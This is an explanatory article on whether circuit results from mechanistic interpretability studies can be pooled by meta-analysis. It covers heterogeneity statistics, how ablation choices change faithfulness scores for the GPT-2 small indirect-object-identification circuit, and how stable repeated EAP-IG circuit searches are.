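# Meta-analysis of mechanistic interpretability findings

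## What a meta-analysis computes and what a circuit study reports

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain how a trained neural network produces its outputs by examining its internal parts. They typically attribute one behaviour to a small group of those parts. For example, they might report that a handful of attention heads (the units that move information from one word of a text to another) let a particular language model complete a particular kind of sentence. Such a group, together with the connections inside it, is called a circuit.

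Meta-analysis statistically combines results from separate studies and is widely used in medicine. When twenty trials have tested the same drug, a meta-analysis produces a single estimate of the drug's effect and a measure of how much the results differ between trials.

Interpretability has a comparable question: do similar circuits form in different models and on different tasks? *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) discusses this as universality. If similar circuits do form, what researchers learn from a small model carries over to models that nobody has examined; otherwise, every model needs its own investigation for every task. A paper about one model cannot settle this, but many papers might if someone can combine their results.

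### Pooling the results of several studies

The reviewer starts by expressing each study's result as an effect size, a number on a scale that all the studies share. In drug trials this is often a risk ratio, the risk of death with the drug divided by the risk without it. Each effect size has a standard error, which measures how far the estimate would typically stray if the researchers repeated the study with fresh participants. The reviewer then averages the effect sizes. Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, a chapter of the handbook of the medical-review organisation Cochrane, describe the usual weighting, by inverse variance:

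$$M = \frac{\sum_i w_i Y_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = \frac{1}{SE_i^2}$$

Here $Y_i$ is the estimate from study $i$ and $SE_i$ is its standard error, so a study with half the standard error gets four times the weight. The standard error of the average is $1/\sqrt{\sum_i w_i}$.

These weights belong to the fixed-effect model, which assumes that every study estimates one and the same true effect and that the results differ only by chance. That is rarely believable, since trials recruit different patients in different countries. The random-effects model gives each study its own true effect and assumes that the true effects come from a common distribution:

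$$Y_i = \mu + \zeta_i + \varepsilon_i$$

In this equation $\mu$ is the mean of the true effects, $\zeta_i$ is the gap between that mean and the true effect in study $i$, and $\varepsilon_i$ is sampling error. The variance of the gaps is tau-squared ($\tau^2$). The weights become $1/(SE_i^2 + \tau^2)$. Adding $\tau^2$ makes them more equal, especially when true effects differ a lot, because even an enormous study estimates only one of those effects.

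Statisticians use the word heterogeneity for variation between results beyond what sampling error explains. Rücker, Schwarzer and colleagues (2008), in *Undue reliance on I2 in assessing heterogeneity may mislead*, give the standard formulas for $k$ studies, using the fixed-effect weights:

$$Q = \sum_i w_i (Y_i - M)^2, \qquad I^2 = \max\left(0, \frac{Q-(k-1)}{Q}\right), \qquad \hat\tau^2 = \max\left(0, \frac{Q-(k-1)}{\sum w_i - \sum w_i^2 / \sum w_i}\right)$$

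Q sums the studies' squared deviations from the pooled estimate, each divided by that study's sampling variance. For $k$ studies without heterogeneity, Q is about $k-1$. I-squared is the share of the observed variation that is not due to sampling error. Tau-squared estimates the variance of the true effects, and its square root, tau, is in the same units as the effects.

Suppose three studies each report a faithfulness score for a circuit, each in a different model. Faithfulness is roughly the share of a model's behaviour that remains when researchers switch off everything outside the circuit. The scores are 0.85, 0.60 and 0.50, each with a standard error of 0.05. Every weight is 1/0.05² = 400, and the mean is 0.65. The scores differ from the mean by 0.20, 0.05 and 0.15. The squares of these differences sum to 0.065, so Q is 400 × 0.065 = 26, whereas chance alone would give about 2. I-squared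 is 24/26, or 92%. Tau-squared is 24/800 = 0.03, so tau is about 0.17.

The fixed-effect model puts a 95% confidence interval of 0.59 to 0.71 around the mean. The random-effects interval runs from 0.45 to 0.85.

Even the wider interval is too narrow, because it treats tau-squared as known when three studies can estimate it only very imprecisely. IntHout, Ioannidis and Borm (2014), in *The Hartung-Knapp-Sidik-Jonkman method for random effects meta-analysis is straightforward*, simulated meta-analyses in which the true average effect was zero. With three trials of equal size and some heterogeneity, the standard method gave a significant result in as many as 17.5% of cases, instead of the intended 5%. A correction that uses the t-distribution with $k-1$ degrees of freedom kept the rate between 4.7% and 5.6%. In the hypothetical example, the same correction widens the interval to 0.20–1.10, which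 covers most of the usual range of a faithfulness score.

A confidence interval concerns the mean. Someone who wants to know what to expect in a fourth model needs a prediction interval, the range in which the true effect of a new, similar study should fall. Deeks and colleagues give a simple version:

$$M \pm t_{k-1}\sqrt{\hat\tau^2 + SE(M)^2}$$

For the three hypothetical circuits, this gives an interval of −0.22 to 1.52, which is too wide to be useful. *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis* (Mátrai, Kói and colleagues, 2026) describes an older version with $k-2$ degrees of freedom, which would give −1.9 to 3.2. The 95% coverage of a prediction interval is an average over many repetitions. In the paper's simulations with few studies, most intervals covered nearly all the true effects but a minority covered far too little, and readers can't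 tell which kind a single published interval is. Deeks and colleagues encourage prediction intervals when there are about five or more studies.

### Why more prompts do not help

Interpretability researchers can make their standard errors almost as small as they like, because it is easy to run a model on more prompts (input texts). If each of the three hypothetical studies had used 100 times as many prompts, the standard error would fall from 0.05 to 0.005, Q would rise to 2,600 and I-squared would rise to 99.9%. Tau-squared would rise only from 0.030 to 0.032, and the random-effects interval would stay at 0.45 to 0.85. The fixed-effect interval would narrow to between 0.644 and 0.656, which contains none of the three scores. Deeks and colleagues warn that a fixed-effect estimate may describe an effect that does not exist in any population.

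The example is slightly unrealistic because it holds the three scores fixed. Rücker and colleagues point out that as studies get larger, each result would move toward its own true value. They simulated this, starting from 70 real trials of clot-dissolving drugs after heart attacks. When they multiplied the precision of every trial by 64, I-squared rose from 18.6% to 96.0%, while tau-squared varied between 0.008 and 0.028 with no systematic change. They conclude that reviewers should decide whether to pool studies by judging whether a spread the size of tau-squared matters in practice.

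*A meta-analysis on the performance of machine-learning based language models* (2025) pooled the accuracy of sentiment classifiers, programs that label a text as positive or negative, from 20 studies. The average accuracy was 0.80, with an interval of 0.75 to 0.85, and Q was 518,042. Test sets in this field are large, so sampling error is tiny and almost any real difference between studies exceeds it. Pooled circuit scores would likely have an I-squared near 100% for the same reason, so it would not be very informative. Tau is the better figure to report, but *What can we learn from 1,000 meta-analyses across 10 different disciplines?* found tau or tau-squared in only about 26% of its sample.

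Adding more models narrows the random-effects interval. Thirty models with the same spread as the hypothetical three would give a mean of 0.65 with an interval of roughly 0.59 to 0.71. The prediction interval for the next model would still run from about 0.29 to 1.01, because the models really do differ, however much data is collected.

*Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) revives an argument that the psychologist Herbert Clark made in 1973 about experiments on words. If an experimenter tests people on some nouns and some verbs and finds a significant difference, the statistics support a claim only about those words, since a different list might have given a different result. Clark called the mistake of generalizing to all nouns and verbs the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. The prompts in a circuit study are also a sample of those the researchers could have written, and using more of them makes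 a claim about one model more precise. But for a claim about language models in general, the unit is the model, so a study of GPT-2 small has a sample size of one however many prompts it uses.

### What a circuit study measures

Rai and colleagues describe a language model as a graph, with components as the nodes and the flow of information between them as the edges. A component can be an attention head, a neuron, a layer or a learned feature, and many studies treat the connections between such units as components too. A circuit is a part of this graph responsible for some behaviour. Researchers find circuits by changing a value inside the model while it runs and observing what happens to the output.

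The simplest intervention is ablation, which means switching a component off. Zero ablation replaces the component's output with zeros, mean ablation with its average output over many prompts, and resampling ablation with its output on one other prompt. The choice matters because values unlike any in training can by themselves make the model fail, and the researcher would then wrongly attribute the failure to the missing component. Zeros are the most arbitrary replacement. An average is safer but can also be unnatural. If a component's outputs lie on a circle, for example, their mean is at the centre, where no output falls. Resampling avoids this problem by using a value the model actually produced.

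Activation patching works with pairs of prompts. In an example from Rai and colleagues, the clean prompt is "The capital city of France is", which the model continues with "Paris", and the corrupted prompt asks about Italy instead, so that the model answers "Rome". The researcher runs the model on both and stores the internal values. Then comes a third run, on the corrupted prompt, in which one component receives the value it had on the clean prompt. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, write the resulting score for component $k$ as

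$$\Delta_F(k) = F\big(M^{(k)}_{\text{patched}}(x_{\text{corr}})\big) - F\big(M(x_{\text{corr}})\big)$$

where $M$ is the model, $x_{\text{corr}}$ the corrupted prompt and $F$ some measure of the output. A common choice for $F$ is the logit difference, the model's score for the right answer minus its score for a chosen wrong one. Put in hypothetical numbers, "Paris" minus "Rome" might be +4 on the clean prompt and −4 on the corrupted one. If patching one attention head lifts the corrupted run from −4 to −1, that head scores 3 and has restored three eighths of the gap.

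Researchers also patch in the opposite direction, putting corrupted values into a clean run. Restoring a clean value tests whether a component is enough to bring back some of the behaviour, while corrupting it tests whether the behaviour depends on that component. A head can pass one test and fail the other, for instance when a second head does the same job. The output measure can also change the result. Rai and colleagues recommend the logit difference partly because plain probability can miss components that make the right answer less likely.

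To build a circuit, the researcher repeats this for every component or connection, keeps those whose effect exceeds some threshold and discards the rest. ACDC, a well-known program that automates the search, removes connections one at a time and leaves out any whose removal changes the output by less than the threshold. A faster method, edge attribution patching, estimates all the effects at once from two forward passes through the model and one backward pass. With either method, someone has to choose the threshold, which determines the size of the circuit.

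The last step is to test the circuit as a whole. The researcher ablates everything outside it and measures how much of the behaviour is left, which is the circuit's faithfulness. One common form is

$$\text{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{F(C) - F(\varnothing)}{F(M) - F(\varnothing)}$$

with $F(C)$ the average output measure when only the circuit $C$ is intact, $F(M)$ the same average for the full model, and $F(\varnothing)$ the average with everything ablated. A score of 1 means that the circuit alone does as well as the whole model. Some papers leave out the baseline, and others report the difference between $F(M)$ and $F(C)$ instead of a ratio. Lan and colleagues add a condition of minimality: removing any single member should make the circuit match the full model less well. Without it a researcher could reach perfect faithfulness by including everything.

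A circuit study publishes a circuit claim, which says that particular components produce a particular behaviour in a particular model, together with the evidence for it. The faithfulness score is the most obvious candidate for an effect size, since it is a single number and most scores fall between 0 and 1. But two papers can both report 0.85 and have measured different quantities. Statisticians call the exact quantity that a study sets out to measure its estimand, and the estimand of a faithfulness score depends on the prompts, the ablation scheme, the output measure and the formula.

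### The comparison with a clinical trial

The parts of a circuit study line up with those of a trial fairly well.

| In a clinical trial | In a circuit study |
|---|---|
| Patient | Prompt |
| Treatment | Ablation or patch of chosen components |
| Control group | The same prompts with the model left alone |
| Outcome, such as survival | Output measure, such as logit difference |
| Effect size, such as a risk ratio | Patching score or faithfulness |
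| One trial | One circuit tested in one model on one task |
| The patients whom doctors will treat next | Models that nobody has examined yet |

In one respect, a circuit study is a stronger design than a clinical trial. A doctor cannot give the same patient both the drug and the placebo at the same moment, but an interpretability researcher runs the model on each prompt with and without the intervention. Because the model's calculations are repeatable, any difference between the two runs is due to the intervention.

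One weakness of circuit studies is that they select the treatment after seeing its effect. A clinical trial tests a drug chosen beforehand, whereas a circuit search tries thousands of components and keeps the ones that changed the outcome. If researchers then score the circuit on the prompts they used to find it, the score will be too high. Testing on new prompts fixes this for the model studied, but it cannot show whether the circuit would appear in another model.

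A harder problem is how models get into the sample. The random-effects model, as Mátrai and colleagues describe it, treats the true effects as independent draws from one distribution. *Bayesian Complete-Pooling in Cross-Subject Classification for Motor Imagery Electroencephalogram* (Davis, 2026) phrases the requirement differently, saying that the size of a study's departure from the mean must not depend on which study it is. Researchers do not choose language models at random. They pick GPT-2 small because it is small, public and already well studied, and a model in which the method failed may never appear in a paper. Trials do not sample hospitals at random either, and reviewers still pool them, but two trials enrol different patients, while two papers on GPT-2 small examine the same learned weights.

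Such overlap can distort an average badly. Suppose that ten papers had studied the first of the three hypothetical models, all finding 0.85, and one paper each had studied the other two. A reviewer who treated the twelve papers as independent would report a mean of 0.80, although the three models average 0.65, and would give it a much narrower interval. The sentiment-classifier meta-analysis used a three-level statistical model to separate variation within studies from variation between them, and attributed about 29% of the variation to differences within studies and 71% to differences between them. A reviewer of circuit papers could correct the counting error by grouping results by model in the same way. This would show how few distinct models had been studied, but it would not increase their number.

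### Whether anyone has pooled circuit results

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a quantitative meta-analysis of circuit results from different papers, though several works come close in different ways.

Some are systematic reviews that do not pool results. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, followed published guidelines for scoping reviews, which map a literature without weighing its evidence. They recorded each source's model architecture, technique, scale and code availability but did not appraise its quality, and they state that a "synthesized effect size" was not their goal. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026) reviews interpretability work on syntax and used two AI tools to help extract information from the papers; its authors checked the answers. The tools looked for the model, the grammatical phenomena, the test materials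 and the name of the method, none of which is a number that could be averaged.

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) is a study of heterogeneity within a single model. Mahale ran circuit discovery on GPT-2 small under 15,840 combinations of defensible settings, all on one task, and measured how much of the variation in the results each setting accounts for. He computed no p-values across the combinations because a designed grid is not an independent sample, and his intervals apply only to that grid.

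Lan and colleagues often use the word "meta-analysis", but in a looser sense. They mean the comments, criticisms, replications, negative results and partial results that relate to a paper and seldom become papers themselves. They propose a public platform to collect them. This would be useful to a reviewer because it would include the failed replications that journals tend to miss, but the proposal does not involve averaging effect sizes.

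The closest example to a true meta-analysis comes from speech medicine. In *Training-Free Cross-Lingual Dysarthria Severity Assessment via Phonological Subspace Analysis*, Muller, Ortiz Barrañón and Roberts (2026) studied dysarthria, slurred or weak speech that follows damage to the nervous system. They fed recordings of 890 speakers to HuBERT, a neural network trained on ordinary English speech, and measured how cleanly its last layer separates classes of sound, such as nasal and oral consonants. Separation was poorer for speakers with more severe dysarthria, with average correlations between −0.50 and −0.56 for the five consonant contrasts in a random-effects meta-analysis. The measurement comes from inside a network and the pooling method is standard, but the "studies" are ten collections of recordings, all passed through the same frozen network. Davis did something similar with 20 sets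 of brain recordings to compare two families of classifier. Both designs can support a prediction about the next dataset, but predicting the result for another network would require taking the same measurement in the same way in ten networks instead of one.

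## The indirect object identification circuit scored under different ablations

Researchers have measured faithfulness inconsistently even within a single network. The best example is a circuit in GPT-2 small. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) described how the model uses it to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right next word is "Mary". Several groups have since rescored the circuit. Any disagreement between their scores must come from the method, because the model and the circuit have not changed.

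### The task and the 26 heads

In the example, Mary is the indirect object, the person who receives the drink, so researchers call the task indirect object identification (IOI). A simple rule solves it: find the names in the sentence, discard the one that occurs twice and output the other. Wang and colleagues claimed that 26 of the model's 144 attention heads carry out this rule, and they sorted those heads into seven roles.

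| Role | Heads | Where they act | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token | 3 | Second "John" | Detect that the name has occurred before |
| Previous token | 2 | Word after the first "John" | Copy information about "John" onto that word |
| Induction | 4 | Second "John" | Detect the repetition by a second route, using what the previous-token heads copied |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Last word | Steer the name movers away from "John" |
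| Name mover | 3 | Last word | Copy the remaining name, "Mary", to the output |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Last word | Do the name movers' job when those are switched off |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Last word | Lower the score of the name they attend to |

Wang and colleagues found the heads by working backward from the output. They replaced one head's output with its value on another prompt, but only along the direct route to a chosen later part of the model, and measured how far the logit difference between the two names fell. This identified the name movers. They then looked for heads that influence the name movers, and continued this way back to the early layers. They found the backup heads by accident. When they switched off all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads compensated.

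### How the published score came to 87%

Wang and colleagues generated prompts from 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 of these prompts, the full model's average logit difference was 3.56 in favour of the correct name.

To score the circuit, Wang and colleagues kept each of the 26 heads running at its listed position and replaced the output of every other head with an average. They had tried zeros, which gave noisy results, perhaps because later parts of the model rely on typical input from earlier ones. The averages came from prompts with three different names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". No name repeats in these "ABC" prompts, so the averages don't indicate which name to discard, but they preserve what all the prompts have in common, including the fact that a name should come next. The researchers averaged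 within each template to keep the grammar constant and left the MLPs, the model's other main layers, running as normal.

With only the circuit intact, the average logit difference fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the published faithfulness is 3.10/3.56, or 87%. This version of the formula does not subtract the score of a fully ablated model.

Wang and colleagues acknowledged that the 87% establishes little. A simpler circuit of 13 heads, without the backup and negative name movers, came within 0.1 of the full model, which made it more faithful than the circuit they proposed. They preferred the larger circuit because of a further test, completeness, which measures how closely the circuit and the model match after the same heads are removed from both. The larger circuit did better when they removed heads at random or a whole role at a time. But when they searched for the most damaging sets of heads,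 they found some that left the circuit and the model 3.09 apart, which is most of the original 3.56.

Variengien, the paper's second author, later tried a stricter test called causal scrubbing. It replaces values throughout the model with values from other prompts wherever this should make no difference if the proposed explanation is correct. In one version, which preserved only the direct interactions between the circuit's heads, the logit difference was 22% of the original, plus or minus 64%. He still thought the circuit was probably one of the best small descriptions of how the model does the task, but concluded that many other paths matter too.

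### Changing the ablation and keeping the circuit

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) describe six choices behind such a score in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. Researchers decide how finely to divide the model, whether to ablate components or connections, what to replace them with, and at which words of the prompt to do so. They also decide whether to destroy information in a clean run or restore it in a corrupted one, and whether to do this inside or outside the circuit. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two made all six choices the same way.

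They then rescored the IOI circuit. Ablating connections gave substantially higher scores than ablating heads, even though it also cuts links between the circuit's 26 heads that are not themselves part of the circuit. Presumably some of those links weaken the preference for the right name, for example by feeding the negative name movers. The version closest to what Wang and colleagues had proposed, with connections ablated and the listed positions respected, had a median score well above 100%, meaning that the circuit usually favoured the right name more strongly than the whole model did.

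Resampling gave lower scores than averaging. The difference was statistically significant for ablated heads (p = 0.00001) but not for ablated connections. An average over many prompts blurs the names together, whereas a resampled value carries information about particular wrong names. The effect is easier to see in another circuit, which recalls whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. Ablating the whole model by averaging reduced it to guessing, with about 33% of answers right. Resampling reduced accuracy to 0%, because the replacement values came from an athlete in a different sport and pointed to that sport.

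The number of prompts averaged matters for the same reason. An average over one prompt is a resample, and adding prompts gradually averages out the names. Miller and colleagues found that faithfulness rose steadily with the number of prompts. Wang and colleagues used about seven per template.

Scores were also consistently lower when Miller and colleagues ablated at every word and ignored the circuit's listed positions. A head can have different effects at different words, so a test that ignores position tests a different circuit. Scores were higher on prompts that mention the repeated name first than on those that mention it second.

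The last choice is purely arithmetic. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all prompts and then divided, while another researcher might divide for each prompt and then average:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[F_C(x)]}{\mathbb{E}[F_M(x)]} \qquad \text{or} \qquad \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{F_C(x)}{F_M(x)}\right]$$

Here $F_C(x)$ and $F_M(x)$ are the logit differences of the circuit and the model on prompt $x$. Suppose the model scores 4, 4 and 0.1 on three prompts and the circuit scores 3, 3 and 1. The first formula gives 7/8.1, or 86%. The second averages 75%, 75% and 1,000% to give 383%. The third prompt dominates this average because the model gives the two names nearly equal logits there, so the denominator is close to zero. In the real data, the second formula gave substantially higher scores, and a few prompts reached tens of thousands of percent. Scores on individual prompts varied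 widely under either formula, so the circuit matches the model on average but often not on a given prompt.

Miller and colleagues tested zero ablation on a toy network, not on the IOI circuit. They knew exactly how the toy network worked because a program had been compiled into its weights. One of its connections carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. The connection counts as part of the circuit under zero ablation, which destroys this information, but not under resampling, which leaves it unchanged. Three automatic search methods had seemed to make mistakes on this network only because researchers had compared circuits found by resampling with a reference circuit based on zero ablation. All three methods scored perfectly against a reference circuit based on resampling.

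The indirect object identification (IOI) circuit's scores under zero and mean ablation also measure different quantities, so neither is a noisy version of the other. With zero ablation, the circuit has to include whatever makes the model predict a name, but with mean ablation it doesn't, because the average activations already provide that information.

### The same heads under three replacement values

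In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) scored the original 26 heads with the baseline-subtracting formula and changed only the replacement value. Faithfulness was 0.956 with averages, 0.644 with resampling, and 0.906 with "optimal" ablation, which replaces each missing component with a constant trained to keep the output as close as possible to the full model's.

These three scores have a standard deviation of 0.17, about the same as the tau of the three hypothetical models used earlier to illustrate heterogeneity. If three papers had each reported one of the real scores, a reviewer who did not record the ablation scheme would see the same amount of heterogeneity and might attribute it to differences between models, even though all three scores come from the same model.

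Even the two mean-ablation scores, 87% and 0.956, do not match. The different formulas cannot plausibly explain the whole gap. If subtraction alone turned Wang and colleagues' figures into 0.956, the fully ablated model would have to prefer the wrong name by about 7 logits, twice as strongly as the intact model prefers the right one. Different prompts and a different reference set for the averages are more likely causes.

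Zhang and colleagues were mainly interested in the model's mistakes. On prompts where GPT-2 small prefers the wrong name, a circuit that explains the model should prefer it too. With mean ablation, the 26 heads agreed with the model on 99.5% of the prompts it got right but on only 15.2% of those it got wrong. Resampling raised agreement on the wrong answers to 40.6% but lowered agreement on the right ones to 91.2%. So resampling looks better for reproducing errors, though mean ablation looks better for faithfulness. Part of the gain in reproducing errors probably comes from the circuit favouring the right name less strongly, which leads to more mistakes of every kind.

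Zhang and colleagues enlarged the circuit by adding 63 combinations of head and position, then tested it on 26,000 new prompts, 225 of which the model got wrong. The share of errors reproduced rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on the other prompts fell only from 99.3% to 98.9%. Many of the recovered errors depended on the object in the sentence, which has no role in the original account of the circuit. When the researchers replaced what the added heads read from the object with what they would have read from "snack", the output changed to the right name in 107 of 137 cases.

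### Which heads a search finds

The choices so far affect the score of a finished circuit, and similar choices affect which heads are included in it. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, searched for the IOI heads by activation patching and compared two ways of corrupting the prompt. One adds random noise to the model's internal representation of a word, and the other replaces the word with a similar one, here changing the second "John" to "Mary". They counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average over all heads.

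The two methods detected different heads. With probability as the output measure, swapping detected one of the three name movers and three of the four S-inhibition heads, while noise detected no name movers and two S-inhibition heads. Noise also made one duplicate-token head appear to harm the model's performance, although Wang and colleagues had evidence that it helps.

Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model into a state that never occurs in ordinary use. On clean prompts, the name movers give the correct name 0.58 of their attention on average. After a swap, they show the same pattern with the two names reversed. After noise, they give 0.26 of their attention to one name and 0.21 to the other, so the noise disrupts the mechanism as well as removing the information.

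Using probability as the measure created a separate problem. After a swap, the model gave the originally correct name an average probability of 0.03. A head that works against that name can therefore lower that average by at most 0.03, and detection required a drop of 0.027. One of the two negative name movers lowered it by 0.022 and went undetected. The logit difference has no lower limit, and using it revealed both heads.

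The results also depended on which word was corrupted. Corrupting the second "John" missed most of the name movers, but corrupting the first "John" and "Mary" revealed all three with almost every technique. Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping words, using the logit difference and trying several choices of which word to corrupt. A reviewer cannot apply this advice to existing papers, and a head may be missing from a published circuit because the search could not have found it.

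### How often GPT-2 small gets the task right

Faithfulness compares a circuit with the full model, so a reviewer also needs to know how well the full model performs. But published figures for a model described as GPT-2 small range from 13% to over 99%.

*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) reports 79.7%. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) reports 13% on one measure and 57% on another, and concludes that the model cannot do the task. Zhang and colleagues found 884 errors in 100,000 prompts, an accuracy of 99.1%.

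| Source | Prompts | What counts as correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 100,000 from 15 templates | Right name scores above the other name | 99.3% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 100,000 from 15 templates | Right name scores above the other name | 99.1% |
| Moghadasi and Ghaderi | 300 from 4 templates | First word generated is the right name | 79.7% |
| Xu | 500 from 1 template | Right name scores above every other token | 13% |
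| Xu | The same | Right name scores above the other name | 57% |

Most of the gap between 80% and 99% comes from the scoring rule. Moghadasi and Ghaderi let the model write freely, so any word other than the right name counted as a failure. The other rule compares only the two names. In Xu's results, a larger model, OLMoE, ranked the right name above the other name on 99.6% of prompts, but above every other token on only 58.6% of the same prompts. On the rest, a function word or punctuation mark often came first. The same thing could often happen with GPT-2 small, since Wang and colleagues found that it gives the right name an average probability of 49%.

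The prompts explain much of what remains. Moghadasi and Ghaderi used eight objects, and the model failed on 42 of the 45 prompts in which someone gives "the keys" to someone else. It failed on only 19 of the other 255, so its accuracy without the keys was 92.5%. This is probably because "the" often follows "the keys to", as in "the keys to the house". Predicting "the" would count as a failure under free generation but wouldn't matter when only the names are compared. Overall accuracy therefore depends on how often one word appears in the test set. Across five random draws of 300 prompts, accuracy ranged from 79.7% to 85.7%.

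Neither explanation accounts for Xu's 57%. That figure uses the same rule as the 99%, and Xu's template is almost the same as the standard example. Unusual wording can lower the model's accuracy under this rule. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence that repeated the right name, errors rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. But the model was still correct about 77% of the time on those prompts, which were designed to mislead it. Sampling error doesn't explain the 57% either, since a proportion based on 500 prompts has a standard error of about two percentage points.

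Xu probably tested a different network from the one Wang and colleagues studied. The paper calls its model both "GPT-2 small" and "GPT-2 124M" without identifying the trained weights. In a companion paper, *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026), "GPT-2 124M" is a network with the same design and size as GPT-2 small, trained separately on a newer collection of web text. If both of Xu's papers used the same weights, the 13% and 57% were not measured on Wang and colleagues' model, and a reviewer who matched studies by model name would combine results from two networks.

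To study errors efficiently, Zhang and colleagues scored circuits on all 884 prompts that the model got wrong but only 10,000 of the 99,116 that it got right. They weighted the results to correct for the oversampling of errors. A reviewer who used the raw counts from that sample would calculate an error rate of 8.1%, when the true rate is 0.9%.

### What to record before comparing two scores

Two faithfulness scores are comparable only if the studies match on everything that can affect the score, or if someone has shown that any differences do not matter. The table lists the fields needed for a comparison, filled in for the published 87% score.

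| Field | Entry for the 87% score |
|---|---|
| Exact model weights | GPT-2 small, as released by OpenAI |
| Test prompts | 15 templates; random names, places and objects; both name orders |
| Output measure | Logit difference between the two names |
| Full model's score | 3.56 |
| Circuit size and unit | 26 attention heads, each at a listed position |
| What the test ablates | Every other head, and these heads at other positions; MLPs stay on |
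| Replacement value | Average over about seven ABC prompts per template |
| Direction | Clean prompt, with information removed outside the circuit |
| Formula | Ratio of averages, with no baseline subtracted |
| How the search found the circuit | Replacing one head's output along direct paths, then inspecting the heads by hand |

Studies should also report how much results vary across prompts, which a ratio of averages doesn't show. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding separate results for the prompts the model gets right and those it gets wrong, with the number of each.

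If a paper gives the average logit differences of the circuit, the full model and the fully ablated model, a reviewer can easily convert scores between the formulas that use averages. Converting to the average of per-prompt ratios requires the results for each prompt.

Zhang and colleagues' results give no way to convert scores between ablation schemes, because they show no stable relationship between the schemes, such as resampling always lowering the score by a third. They scored eight circuits with both schemes, four for IOI in GPT-2 small and four for a task in which a much smaller model fills in a program's documentation. On each task, researchers had found one circuit by hand and the other three with automatic methods.

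| Task | Circuit | Mean ablation | Resampling | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Found by hand | 0.956 | 0.644 | −0.312 |
| IOI | ACDC | 1.167 | 0.887 | −0.280 |
| IOI | Edge attribution patching | 0.987 | 0.905 | −0.082 |
| IOI | Edge Pruning | 1.486 | 1.002 | −0.484 |
| Documentation | Found by hand | 1.017 | 0.765 | −0.252 |
| Documentation | ACDC, lower threshold | 0.729 | 0.918 | +0.189 |
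| Documentation | ACDC, higher threshold | 0.990 | 0.866 | −0.124 |
| Documentation | Edge attribution patching | 0.651 | 0.842 | +0.191 |

Resampling lowered six of the scores and raised two. The average change is −0.14, with a standard deviation of 0.24, so a reviewer who subtracted 0.14 from every mean-ablation score would typically be wrong by more than 0.14. Treating the ablation scheme as a moderator, a recorded feature that may explain why results differ, could estimate the average gap between schemes but could not predict what any one circuit would have scored under another scheme.

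Rescoring is a better option. Anyone with the model's weights, the prompts and the list of components can rerun a circuit under whichever ablation scheme the review has chosen, whereas medical reviewers can rarely repeat a trial with a different outcome measure. Miller and colleagues' AutoCircuit software library supports zero, mean and resampling ablation. Rescoring would put published circuits on a common scale, but it would disadvantage some of them, because a circuit found with one kind of ablation may lack components that only another kind would have revealed.

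## Repeating circuit discovery on the same model and task

Rescoring takes a published list of components as given, but the list is also a result, and a second search on the same model might return a different one. A meta-analysis needs a standard error for each result. The calculation is familiar for a faithfulness score, but it is less obvious what the standard error of a list would be. Several groups have tried to find out by repeating the search many times.

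### How EAP-IG chooses a circuit

Many of these groups used edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) introduced in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*. It scores the connections between components, called edges. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges by Mahale's count. Patching each one exactly takes two forward passes per prompt, so a set of 1,000 prompts would need about 65 million passes. EAP-IG estimates the effects instead:

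1. Run the model on a clean prompt and its corrupted partner, and store what every component outputs.
2. For each edge, subtract the clean output of the sending component from its corrupted output.
3. Blend the two prompts in several proportions by mixing the numerical representations of their words. For each blend, compute the gradient, which is how fast the output measure changes as the signal into the receiving component changes.
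4. Average these gradients and multiply by the difference from step 2. This is the edge's score for one pair of prompts.
5. Average the scores over all pairs and keep the edges with the largest averages.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) gives the formula for a whole component $c$:

$$\hat{e}_c = \big(a_c(x') - a_c(x)\big)^{\top} \cdot \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=0}^{m-1} \frac{\partial L\big(z' + \tfrac{k}{m}(z - z')\big)}{\partial a_c}$$

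Here $a_c$ is the component's output, $x$ and $x'$ are the clean and corrupted prompts, $z$ and $z'$ are their word representations, $L$ is the output measure and $m$ is the number of blends.

The older method, plain edge attribution patching, uses only the gradient at the clean prompt, which can be zero even when the edge matters. Suppose the output rises one-for-one with an activation until the activation reaches 1, then stays flat. If the activation is 2 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, patching lowers the output by 1, but the older method gives a score of zero because the gradient at 2 is zero. Averaging the gradient between 0 and 2 gives 0.5, since it is 1 for half the distance and 0 for the other half. The score is then (0 − 2) × 0.5 = −1, which is correct. In a real network the result is only approximate.

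### Overlap and its chance level

Researchers usually compare two circuits with the Jaccard index, the number of edges (or heads) that both contain divided by the number that at least one contains:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Identical circuits score 1 and circuits with no edges in common score 0. Partial overlap scores lower than a reader might expect, since two circuits of equal size that share two thirds of their edges have an index of only 0.5. Differences in size also limit the score. A circuit of 5 edges and one of 20 cannot score above 0.25, even if the larger contains all of the smaller.

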